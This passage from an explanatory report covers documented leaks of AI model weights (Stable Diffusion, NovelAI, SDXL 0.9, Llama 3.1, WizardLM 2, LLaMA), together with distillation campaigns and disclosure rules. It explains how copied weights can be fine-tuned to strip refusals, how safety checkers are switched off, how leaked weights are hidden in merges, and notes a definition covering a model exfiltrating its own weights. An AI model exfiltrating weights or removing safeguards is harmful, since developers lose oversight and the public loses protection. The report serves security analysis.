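# Documented leaks of AI model weights and what they show about security

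## Model weights and what counts as a leak

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. They are stored in ordinary computer files, which anyone with access can copy. Since 2022, unauthorized people have obtained the weights of several models, including image generators and Meta's language model LLaMA. These leaks make up most of the public evidence on how well AI companies protect their models, although the leaked models are all far less powerful than the best ones companies have today.

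### What the file contains and why a copy is enough

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI models, passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The weights set how strongly each part of one layer affects each part of the next. Training starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the model's outputs with examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved file is called a checkpoint. One training run therefore produces a series of related files, and a leaked file may be an early or unfinished version.

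A person who has a checkpoint needs little else to use it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists two other requirements. The first is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which an attacker might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. Building the same model from scratch is far harder. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the builder would also need the data and the know-how.

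The developer also cannot control a copy that someone else runs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that the host of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas people who run their own copies may never install the correction. They can also switch off any filters the developer placed around the model and retrain it to drop its refusals.

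The size of the file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model with 7 billion weights fills about 14 gigabytes, one with 70 billion fills 140 gigabytes, and one with a trillion fills two terabytes. RAND, relying on an outside estimate for GPT-4, put the frontier models of 2024 in the terabytes and argued that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Size helps only if the developer monitors or limits the traffic leaving its servers, because a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer 140 gigabytes in about 19 minutes and two terabytes in less than four and a half hours. A more promising defence, also from RAND, is to keep the file behind an interface that runs the model and resists copying, since most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

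### How people alter and share a copy

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so the software rounds each weight to one of a few levels and keeps a scaling factor for each small block of weights. A 140-gigabyte model shrinks to a little over 35 gigabytes and runs on much cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. Because rounding discards information, nobody can recover the exact original weights from a quantised model.

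Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of new examples. It changes an existing model's behaviour at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can use it to undo that training.

Merging needs no training at all. In the simplest version, a program takes two models with the same architecture and averages each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other:

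*w*(merged) = *a* × *w*(first) + (1 − *a*) × *w*(second)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the first model's share of the merged model. Merging tends to work best when both models were fine-tuned from the same original model. A merged model can also contain part of a leaked model under a different name.

People often share large files by torrent. The torrent software cuts the file into pieces, and each person who downloads it also supplies pieces to others. To join, a person needs only a short link containing a digital fingerprint of the contents. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can delete a copy from their own servers. Bengio and colleagues consider such deletions a real barrier to casual users. A torrent has no central copy to delete, so the file stays available as long as someone keeps sharing it.

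### Who holds the file

Bengio and colleagues rank the ways of sharing a model by what the user may do, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models released with their weights, training data and code. For leaks, it is more useful to classify models by who has the weights. This adds two arrangements that their ranking omits, the customer's copy and the gated release.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do |
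| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted service | The developer, and any cloud company that runs the model for it | Block a user, change the model, switch it off |
| Copy held by a customer | The developer and the customer | Enforce the contract |
| Gated release | The developer and every applicant whom it approves | Refuse new applicants, enforce the licence |
| Staged release of weights | The developer and a first small group, later a wider one | Delay or cancel the later stages |
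| Open release | Anyone who downloads them | Stop offering its own copy |

In a hosted service, the user sends requests and gets answers back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, as OpenAI does in an example from Bengio and colleagues, but the weights file stays where it was. A customer may want its own copy of the weights to keep its data in-house, and an early-access customer may get one before the general release. Once a customer has a copy, the security of the weights also depends on that customer's computers and staff.

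In a gated release, every approved applicant receives a copy of the weights that could leak. A gated release can also be staged, with researchers getting access first and the public some weeks later. Bengio and colleagues note that staging can help expose faults before a model is widely available. However, it also means that a growing number of outsiders hold the weights before the public does.

### What a leak is

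A leak happens when weights reach people whom the developer did not authorise to have them. This can happen when an intruder breaks in, an employee misconfigures a server, or an approved recipient passes on a copy. A spy who takes a copy and keeps it secret has also caused a leak, though the public may never hear of it. Weights that get out a week before the developer planned to publish them count as leaked too, because the recipients did not yet have permission.

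A leak counts as weight theft only if the taker was never given the weights and got them by breaking in or by exceeding a more limited form of access. An approved applicant who posts the file online has broken the terms of access but has not stolen the weights in this sense. Bengio and colleagues write that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft. Taken literally, that overlooks NovelAI, a small company whose image models leaked through a break-in in October 2022, but the statement is easier to defend if it refers to the leading developers. RAND, counting leaks of every kind, found that at least one and arguably two leading models had leaked permanently, and cited press reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral.

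The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, defines exfiltration as an unauthorised person, or the model itself, gaining access to weights or "associated assets" in secure storage or transferring them out of it. Developers who sign the code promise an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach of this kind within five days of learning that their model was involved. Access alone meets the definition, but it fits a case like LLaMA badly because a recipient who passes on a copy takes nothing out of the developer's storage.

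New York narrowed its disclosure rule for model weights before finalising it. The RAISE bill that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to disclose theft, inadvertent release and unauthorised access to weights, according to the law firm Hunton in *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. According to another law firm, Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the final version takes effect in January 2027 and covers unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, only where death or bodily injury results, so the loss of a complete model would not by itself trigger that clause.

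Two other kinds of incident are often called leaks. One is the release of source code, the instructions that programmers write. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can isolate as a single digital object, with technical know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival can get good ideas from leaked code, but without the weights it still has to train a model. When the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in 2026, the models behind the tool did not. Leaked weights, however, can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

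Unauthorised use of a hosted model, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, differs from a leak of model weights. Unauthorised users get answers, possibly dangerous ones, until the developer notices and cuts them off. The New York bill of 2025 was right to list this separately from incidents involving weights, because a developer cannot cut off users of a leaked model.

### WizardLM 2, a release that Microsoft took back

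On 15 April 2024 the WizardLM team at Microsoft Research Asia announced a family of language models called WizardLM 2 in *Introducing WizardLM-2*. The team put the weights of the largest and smallest models on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and redistribute them, and promised the middle one within days. Microsoft removed the models a few hours later. The next day the team apologised in a post quoted by Android Authority, saying it had not released a model for months, did not know the new procedure well, and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, meaning harmful or offensive output. A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* cites an employee who said that models needed approval from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board before publication.

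By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI said in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that it had put the largest model online for its customers at almost the same moment Microsoft withdrew it. That model was a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

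WizardLM 2 is better described as an open release that the developer regretted than as a leak. The team intended the public to have the weights, unlike an employee who exposes a private file by mistake. The people who copied the files took them from the developer's own page, under an explicit licence and after a public invitation, and could not have known about an internal board. The case for calling it a leak is that the team skipped a step Microsoft required, so the company had never approved the release, and its prompt withdrawal suggests that it did not want the weights in circulation. The effect was also the same as a leak's, because a few hours online were enough to make the release permanent.

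### Distillation, where no weights move

In distillation, one model learns by imitating the outputs of another. A company can send a large number of prompts to a rival's hosted model, collect the answers, and train its own model on the pairs. Developers openly distill their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it is disputed.

In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies, they said, used the developers' own interfaces,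 cloud providers, resellers, and a grey market of proxies that hid where the requests came from. According to Just Security, Anthropic had already accused three of the six in February of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Some of the advisory's details are imprecise. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025, though they came out in August and September 2025. The method is still clear enough. The imitator works from a model's text output and ends up with a different set of weights, often in a different architecture, which reflects only the abilities that its prompts drew out. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House official whose April 2026 memo condemned the practice, said that the copyists could not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington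 Examiner article *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

So the campaigns fall outside the definition of a leak, however much they may have cost the American companies. The agencies' advice shows the practical difference. They urge developers to look for suspicious accounts and to alter the answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Both measures depend on the developer still running the only copy of the model, and in each of the following cases it no longer did:

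- **August 2022:** The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, circulate shortly before their planned public release, as those of some later models also do.
- **October 2022:** Intruders break into NovelAI, and its image models spread online.
- **March 2023:** An approved applicant passes on a copy of Meta's LLaMA.
- **January 2024:** A quantised copy of an early Mistral model appears online, by way of an early-access customer.

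## Weights that escaped shortly before a planned release: Stable Diffusion and later cases

The best-known early staged release was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that time. Some later developers instead gave the complete model to a first group of researchers or business partners and planned to publish it days or weeks later. At least three of these models leaked before their planned release.

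### Why staged releases leak

Everyone in the first group can copy the file, and only one of them has to publish it. Suppose that each of *n* recipients has the same small probability *p* of passing the file on, and that they act independently. The probability of a leak is then

*P*(leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 1,000 recipients has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the probability of a leak is 63%. To get that below 5%, the developer would have to cut each recipient's chance to about one in 20,000. These inputs are illustrative, but a developer with a long list of recipients needs to vet them extremely well, and a quick application form is unlikely to do that.

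Enforcement is also weak. If all the recipients have identical files, the developer can't easily tell who posted one. Even if it could, a company about to release the model publicly has little to gain from suing a researcher who posted it a week early, and the recipients can work this out.

People have less reason to seek a leaked copy of a model if they can soon get it legally. But a recipient who is tempted to share the model early can also reason that nobody will be much worse off.

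### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into an image. Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, and the London startup Stability AI supplied the computing power. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* opened the weights to researchers who applied for access and promised a public release "soon". The French news site ActuIA dates the announcement to 10 August 2022 and puts the number of researchers at about 1,000. More than 10,000 other people were already testing a hosted version on the chat platform Discord, where they made 1.7 million images a day, but they did not have the weights.

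The researchers got their copies of the weights from a Hugging Face repository, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v-1-3-original* (2022), created on the day of the announcement. *stable diffusion* (Rombach, 2022), an update to the project's public code, limited the weights to research and barred recipients from sharing them without the authors' explicit consent. No technical measure enforced these terms. Hugging Face lists the full version of the v1.3 checkpoint at 7.7 gigabytes, which takes about ten minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, and the model ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

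A copy soon reached 4chan, an anonymous message board, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August, a week after the researchers' release and five days before the public one. Solaiman puts it 12 days after the first hosted release, which gives the same date if she counted from about 5 August. That is plausible, since The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reproduces a tester's post from 7 August. Counting from the researchers' release on 10 August would put the leak on the day of the public release, which contradicts the other accounts. Nobody has publicly established who posted the file.

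Neither the database nor ActuIA names the checkpoint that leaked, but it was most likely v1.3, the latest that researchers had. Rombach's update offered them v1.1, v1.2 and v1.3. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) added v1.4 only with the public release. Version 1.3 was close to the finished product, since both it and v1.4 continued from v1.2 on the same kind of data, v1.3 for 195,000 training steps and v1.4 for 225,000.

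The leaked researchers' version lacked the safety checker and invisible watermark that Esser's update added to the accompanying software. The checker screens finished images for explicit content, and the watermark helps viewers identify an image as machine-made. The change history in Protect AI's *CompVis / stable-diffusion-v-1-3-original* (2024), a security scanner's page on the repository, shows that the developers added the weights first and the safety module some time later. Rombach had warned in the documentation that the training data included adult material and that the model was unfit for products without further safety measures.

 

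This difference is easy to overrate, because the safeguards were in the software around the weights, not in the weights themselves. Anyone who downloaded the official version could switch the checker off, which *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes as trivial. The same paper notes that the beta testing reportedly included no deliberate attempts to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The Decoder had reported before the release that the downloadable model would not have the hosted version's limits on sexual and violent requests. The leak let people use the model without those limits five days before the official release did.

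Stability AI went ahead with the planned release on 22 August. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company wrote that the response had overwhelmed everyone involved, and did not mention the leak. The new licence allowed commercial use and redistribution but prohibited a list of harmful uses. In October, days after the break-in at NovelAI, Stability's chief executive Emad Mostaque cited the leak in a public question session as one of the ways in which the company had "come under attack" (transcribed in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*).

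### Stable Diffusion 1.5, a dispute over who could publish

Later that month Stability AI called a release by one of its own collaborators a leak. Runway had put version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, and Stability asked the site to remove it. Hugging Face's public list, *takedown-notices*, has an entry for Stability dated 20 October 2022. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability had called the model a leak of its intellectual property. He flagged the page as disputed, left the model up, and asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

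Runway's chief executive replied that the model continued research by Esser and Rombach, that the existing licence covered it, and that there had been no breach. He thanked Stability for "the compute donation". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

Earlier in October, Mostaque had said that 1.5 was late because the developers wanted more time to consider "edge cases of danger" and lawyers were working on transferring the project from the university group to Stability. He also mentioned pressure from the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo. In the same session he said that Stability's own developers had contracts allowing them to release any model they worked on, so "legally, we can't stop them". That clause would not have covered Runway's staff, but it shows how little control Stability had kept over releases.

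Runway had helped to make the model and held its copy legitimately, which sets the episode apart from the August leak. It counts as a leak only if Runway needed Stability's permission to release the model. Stability's retreat suggests that its claim was weak, though it may have had a good case and still backed down, since a public fight with a partner would have been damaging. The companies' accounts also changed with the circumstances. Brooks (2023), testifying to the US Senate for Stability, said that the company "took over the exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion in 2022. In a later news report about images of child abuse in the model's training data, collected by the AI Incident Database, a Stability spokesperson stressed that the company had not released version 1.5.

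### SDXL 0.9, July 2023

By the next summer Stability AI was again releasing models in stages. In late June 2023 it announced SDXL 0.9, whose main model had 3.5 billion weights, about four times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4. It offered the weights under a non-commercial, research-only licence to people who applied through Hugging Face with an academic email address. Everyone else could use the model through hosted services run by Stability AI and partners such as NightCafe. Stability AI planned an open release of version 1.0 for mid-July.

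The weights were on torrent sites by about the end of the first week of July, in a 91.3-gigabyte package. SDXL's two models have 6.6 billion weights in total, which would take up about 26 gigabytes at four bytes each, so the package probably held the same models in several formats.

Civitai (2023), a site where people share image models, kept a dated log of what followed. On 9 July it recorded that Stability had opened the Hugging Face downloads to everyone, without an announcement that Civitai could find. By 11 July the application form was back, but Stability was accepting all applicants. The form could still show people the licence and collect their names, but it no longer restricted access.

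Civitai had uploaded a copy to its own site but kept it closed until Stability gave permission. It also warned of malicious files disguised as SDXL. Older .ckpt checkpoint files can contain code that runs when someone opens them, whereas the newer safetensors format stores only the model's weights. Civitai told users that the real model would come only as safetensors and that they should never open a suspicious .ckpt file. People who are impatient for a model and have no official source are easy targets for this trick.

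Stability published SDXL 1.0 on 26 July, about a week later than Civitai had expected. Joe Penna, a Stability employee, told Reddit users that it had a new base model, a new refiner (the second model, which adds fine detail) and a new VAE (which converts between the model's compressed picture and pixels).

His list was awkward for anyone who had built add-ons on 0.9. A common type of add-on, the LoRA, is a small file of changes to a model's weights, which might teach it a particular character or drawing style:

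*W*(adapted) = *W*(base) + Δ

Training finds a Δ that works well with one particular base. If the developer replaces the base, the old Δ is added to weights it was never fitted to. It may still work tolerably if the two versions are similar, but the add-on's maker has to test it and may have to retrain it. Add-on makers who waited for 1.0 avoided this, while those who started with the leaked version risked wasting their work and splitting the supply of add-ons between two versions.

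### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

The third case involved a much larger file. Meta said in April 2024 that it was still training a language model with more than 400 billion weights, and it published Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July. Both the model and a set of test scores leaked before the release. Dataconomy (2024) reported on the scores.

GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter published on release day, reported that the file was almost 820 gigabytes and had reached 4chan after an accidental exposure on Hugging Face. That size is consistent with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, which come to 810 gigabytes. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) is timestamped 01:25 on 23 July and describes the model as already available for download. This supports the view that the leak came at least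 several hours before the release and is compatible with the usual estimate of about a day.

The source of the copy is less certain. Wallstreetcn pointed to Microsoft's cloud service Azure, but it may have meant only the source of the leaked scores, which its article also covers. Several companies probably had the model early. According to *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant*, IBM offered it to customers on the day of release, both on IBM's cloud and on their own machines, which would have been hard to arrange without an advance copy. Meta went ahead with its launch and does not appear to have commented publicly on the leak.

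Llama 3.1 405B was the most capable of the three models for its time as a general-purpose system. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Llama 3.1-405B*, ranks it second of the 67 models it tracked at release, although it has since fallen to 169th of 248. Yet the leak gave outsiders very little. The download takes about 18 hours at 100 megabits per second, by which time most of the head start over the official release had gone, and hardly anyone had hardware that could run the model.

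### What a leak costs a developer that meant to publish anyway

A company that sells access to a model loses its exclusivity when the weights leak. Stability AI and Meta were about to give up theirs voluntarily, so the direct financial loss was small. Stability's paid website for Stable Diffusion opened around 21 August 2022, a day or so before anyone could download the model for free. Stability had more to lose with SDXL 0.9 because the hosted services had about a month of exclusivity, though the research-only licence still gave businesses a reason to pay. Fortune (2024) reports that investors valued Stability at $1 billion in 2022, the year of the first leak. It links Mostaque's resignation in 2024 to quarrels with investors and departures of senior staff.

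The developer also loses control over which version people use. This mattered little for Stable Diffusion, where v1.3 and v1.4 were nearly the same, and more for SDXL, where people could build on a base model that Stability was about to replace.

The most serious effect of an early leak is that the developer loses the option to change course. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in the first stage can fix the model or cancel the release only if the first group has kept the file to itself. Neither Stability AI nor Meta is known to have found such a fault, so neither leak is known to have prevented a fix or cancellation. Their waits were also too short for much of a search. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. A developer that staged its release for that long would benefit more from the delay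 and have more to lose from a leak, but its recipients would also have more time to leak the file.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by letting people test a hosted model before they hand out any weights. Stability's Discord test drew ten times as many people as its research release, and none of them received a file they could leak. Researchers still need the weights for some work, such as examining a model's internal workings or checking how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards. For that work, a developer could start with a few dozen recipients instead of a thousand. At the one-in-a-thousand chance per recipient used above, limiting the release to 30 people would lower the probability of a leak from 63% to about 3%.

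## The break-in at NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service, run by the US company Anlatan LLC, that uses AI to write stories and draw anime-style pictures. In October 2022 an intruder stole its image models, three days after they went on sale. Unlike Stability AI and Meta, NovelAI had no plan to publish its models, and its image business depended on customers being unable to run them on their own computers.

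### What NovelAI sold

Anlatan started in 2021 with story writing and had about 40,000 users within three months. It added image generation on 3 October 2022. Customers compared prices in a Reddit thread that the company's community manager, ainiwaffles, opened for the launch. Subscriptions started at $10 a month, and pictures made in a batch cost about five credits each. Extra credits were $3.79 for 2,000, which comes to just under a cent per picture.

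The models were modified versions of Stable Diffusion, which NovelAI had received for research before the public launch. NovelAI trained them on Danbooru, a website whose users upload anime illustrations and tag them in great detail. Customers could therefore ask for "short hair" or "green scarf" and usually get it.

NovelAI described its changes to Stable Diffusion in a blog post that month. Stable Diffusion had been trained on pictures cropped to squares, which cuts off heads and feet, so the people it generated often lacked them too. NovelAI grouped its training pictures by shape and filled each training batch from a single group, so it usually had to trim fewer than 32 pixels. It tripled the maximum prompt length to 225 tokens by encoding the text in pieces and joining the results. It also used the output of the text encoder's second-to-last layer, while Stable Diffusion uses the last.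 With the last layer, a request for the character Hatsune Miku in a red dress tended to turn her hair and eyes red as well.

One customer in the launch thread called the result "insanely" better than plain Stable Diffusion. Another liked being able to draw the same character repeatedly without the hairstyle or eye colour changing. When someone asked for a version to run at home, a third customer pointed out that people could then redistribute the models, which would be bad for the company's business.

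### What the intruder took

The break-in took place on 6 October. NovelAI soon announced that some of its software and source code had leaked, according to novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a log for Chinese users of image generators. That description does not mention the weights, but the company confirmed their loss in takedown notices the following month. On 12 November it complained to Google about people distributing "leaked checkpoint" files. A user copied these notices into a Hugging Face discussion page, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. On 30 November NovelAI told GitHub, under penalty of perjury, that a user was distributing "our model and development code". In that notice, published by GitHub (2022), NovelAI said the user's files included its backend software, hydra, from a private repository.

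How the intruder got in is much less certain. Analytics India Magazine reported about a week later that a 4chan user had extracted the model through "an exploit on GitHub". The magazine gave no source or technical details, and the phrase could mean a software flaw or a stolen password. NovelAI's notice does support the idea that the intruder reached its private repositories. The weights were probably stored elsewhere, because GitHub normally blocks files over 100 megabytes and a Stable Diffusion checkpoint is several gigabytes. Programmers sometimes leave the keys to a storage server in their code, and an intruder who finds them can download whatever is stored there. Nobody has published evidence that this happened at NovelAI.

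Nobody has publicly identified the intruder either. But no public evidence points to an insider who already had the weights. So the break-in is the clearest known case of weight theft, despite the 2026 statement that no such theft is confirmed.

The stolen files included at least two anime models, which later users knew as "animefull" and "sfw" (safe for work). An anonymous user guide, Rentry's *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, cites the leaked code as evidence that NovelAI had removed comics from its training data, which would explain why the service could not draw comic pages.

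Copies of the files spread from 4chan by torrent and through links on GitHub and Google's services. One GitHub repository that listed where to download them had at least 23 copies by the end of November.

### The dispute over the AUTOMATIC1111 interface

Software to run the leaked models already existed. A programmer known as AUTOMATIC1111 maintained a popular free interface for Stable Diffusion, which people used in a browser on their own computers. According to novelai.dev, by 10 October it could run on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. The interface did not yet support one NovelAI feature, the hypernetwork.

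NovelAI uses "hypernetwork" to mean a small extra network that steers a large one. As Stable Diffusion builds a picture, it compares each region with "keys" computed from the prompt and uses the "values" attached to the keys that match best. NovelAI's hypernetworks change the keys and values and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The company reported that they performed especially well compared with fine-tuning when there were few examples of a subject. It also wrote that one of its developers, Kurumuz, had begun work on the technique in 2021, at first to control text.

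After the leak, AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks to his interface, which made the leaked hypernetworks usable there. Analytics India Magazine reported that NovelAI's team accused him of stealing its code. According to the log on novelai.dev, which relies on a Reddit post, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI made a similar accusation. A manager of the Stable Diffusion community then asked AUTOMATIC1111 to remove the feature, saying that NovelAI's core developers believed it must be connected to the leaked code.

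He refused and was banned from the community's Discord server. He said that he had written the code himself, drawing on older open-source work, and that the disputed function had been public since 21 December 2021. He argued that hypernetworks were not unique to the leaked models and accused NovelAI of using his code.

Analytics India Magazine sided with AUTOMATIC1111, calling the allegations unfounded and saying his code was public before NovelAI's. The code he said NovelAI had taken from him may have been public first, but his hypernetwork support could not have been, because he added it after the leak. His appeal to earlier work is also incomplete. A 2016 paper by David Ha and colleagues had introduced hypernetworks, but those generate or modify another model's weights, and NovelAI described its own method as entirely different. To load NovelAI's files, AUTOMATIC1111 had to match NovelAI's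 design. He could have done that without copying any code, since a weights file usually reveals the name and size of each layer. He may therefore have needed the leaked files to build the feature even if he copied no code.

Meanwhile, Stability AI, which had given NovelAI early access to Stable Diffusion, took over the Reddit forum about the model, removed most of its moderators and deleted a link to the interface. The company soon backed down, and David Ha, who had joined it days earlier, announced the reversal.

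On 11 October the interface gained a setting that brought its pictures close to those of NovelAI's paid service. The close match is good evidence that the leaked weights were genuine, because an image generator starts from random noise and should produce the same picture only with the same weights, prompt, settings and starting noise. In November users worked out how two of the service's editing tools operated. One, Enhance, enlarges a picture by up to 1.5 times and then has the model redraw it lightly over 50 steps.

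### Anything V3, OrangeMix and the trouble with merged models

Other people used the leaked weights to make new models. One of the best known was Anything V3, an anime model that many later makers used as a starting point. Hugging Face's *Anything V3*, a copy of its documentation, advertises support for Danbooru tags. That doesn't prove the model descended from NovelAI's, since other anime models supported the tags too and anyone could train on Danbooru. But the makers of later models took this descent for granted. One of them, on Hugging Face, described a model with "a Anything V3 base that had most of the NAI removed" (NAI is the users' abbreviation for NovelAI).

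The OrangeMix family offers much firmer evidence, because its maker published the recipes. Hugging Face's *OrangeMixs* lists two NovelAI models and Anything V3 among the ingredients, and states openly that the NovelAI model is "also a leak". The recipe for AbyssOrangeMix3, or AOM3, shows how such a merge works. The maker wanted to add explicit content to an earlier model, AOM2, without changing how it drew faces and bodies. NovelAI's full model had learned from explicit pictures and the "sfw" model supposedly had not, so subtracting one from the other should leave mostly what the explicit pictures had taught. The maker added half of this difference to AOM2:

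*W*(step 1) = *W*(AOM2) + 0.5 × [*W*(full) − *W*(sfw)]

The second step used gape60, a version of NovelAI's full model that someone had fine-tuned on still more explicit pictures:

*W*(AOM3) = *W*(step 1) + 0.5 × [*W*(gape60) − *W*(full)]

The maker applied both steps to most parts of the network and skipped the parts that seemed to spoil the style. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

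*W*(AOM3) = *W*(AOM2) + 0.5 × [*W*(gape60) − *W*(sfw)]

The leaked full NovelAI model cancels out, so its name does not appear in the final equation. It still influences the result through gape60, which began as a copy of it.

The origin of a merged model is harder to establish without its recipe. The OrangeMix page gives a SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, for each NovelAI file. Anyone with a copy of the leak can use these hashes to check whether their files are the same. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a merged model's hash can't be used to identify the models it was made from.

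Repeated merging also dilutes the leaked weights. Averaging a model equally with an unrelated one halves the leaked weights' share, so three rounds reduce it to an eighth of what it was. The OrangeMix maker noticed that older ingredients "seem to gradually fade away" and mixed NovelAI's models back in for a new release in November 2023. The share can also rise by accident when a supposedly unrelated ingredient contains leaked weights.

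Some makers lost track of what their models contained. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user wanted to avoid building on the leak by accident. The maker answered that the leak might have entered through a merge, but he had forgotten which models he had used. He promised a clean version later, because remaking the current one would be expensive. The maker of the model with "most of the NAI removed" listed two of its ingredients as question marks.

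In such cases people compare images instead. The Hugging Face user alexds9, in *Was the model merged with NAI or AnythingV3?*, thought it "pretty obvious" from such a comparison that a model called HD-22 came from one of those two models. This is weaker evidence than a recipe, because two models trained separately on Danbooru can also produce similar images.

### What became of NovelAI

NovelAI survived the leak and was still selling pictures and stories in 2026. In March 2023 it was among the first of CoreWeave's cloud customers to use Nvidia's H100 chips, and that November it released a new image model built on SDXL. According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, its V4.5 model is "completely original". The number of subscriptions it lost because of the leak is unknown.

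A customer in the launch thread had suggested that a leak might not be fatal if a company updates its models often enough, because piracy then becomes only a nuisance. NovelAI's subscribers did get better models after October 2022, but outsiders also improved the leaked ones, so the company had to keep ahead of models partly derived from its own.

On 20 August 2024, NovelAI itself published its oldest full anime model on a page titled *nai-anime-v1-full*. This is almost certainly the model that had leaked as "animefull", or a very close version of it. NovelAI offered the weights for research and personal use under a non-commercial licence and did not mention the leak. It later released its second anime model in the same way. Anyone testing whether a merged model contains NovelAI's weights can now compare it with an official copy.

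### The complaint about artists' work

Many people had little sympathy for NovelAI because of how it had trained its models. NovelAI confirmed on Twitter that it had trained on Danbooru, whose users had copied many of the site's pictures without permission from artists' pages on Twitter and the Japanese art site Pixiv. Danbooru's operators replied that they did not support or condone the training. The Japanese lawyer Kosuke Terauchi noted at the time that Japan had allowed such training since a 2018 change in the law, while in the United States it depended on fair use. In its blog post, NovelAI explained its training methods at length but did not address the artists' consent.

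Before the break-in, a user named anon7631 wrote in the launch thread that NovelAI had not committed plagiarism, but that it was "slimy" to train on pictures and tags that a crowd had supplied for free and then lock the model away from that crowd. The user argued that anything built on open material should be at least as open as the original. Another customer replied that anyone who thought so little of NovelAI's labour should do the work themselves. anon7631 answered that the artists, the taggers and the makers of Stable Diffusion had done far more of the work. After the leak, the argument became a defence of copying. In the Hugging Face discussion of Anything V3, a user asked whether NovelAI's own use of art was not "piracy" too.

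This is a reasonable objection to NovelAI's claim that it alone should profit from the model, but it does not show that the leak helped the artists. They were not paid and had no say, and anyone could now freely run, alter and merge a model that could imitate their work. The maker of OrangeMix acknowledged that the model had been leaked and that its training data might be illegal, wrote that this "should be watched carefully", and kept using the model.

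## The LLaMA leak, March 2023: a copy passed on by an approved applicant

Five months after the break-in at NovelAI, someone posted Meta's newest language models, the LLaMA family, on 4chan. Meta was emailing download links to researchers who applied for them, and the leaked package contained one of those links, which still worked. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke into Meta.

### The application form

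Meta had been more open with Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, which it released in November 2022 with weights that anyone could download. Scientists objected that it cited papers that did not exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days, as Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave this reaction as the reason for restricting LLaMA, writing on X that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone.

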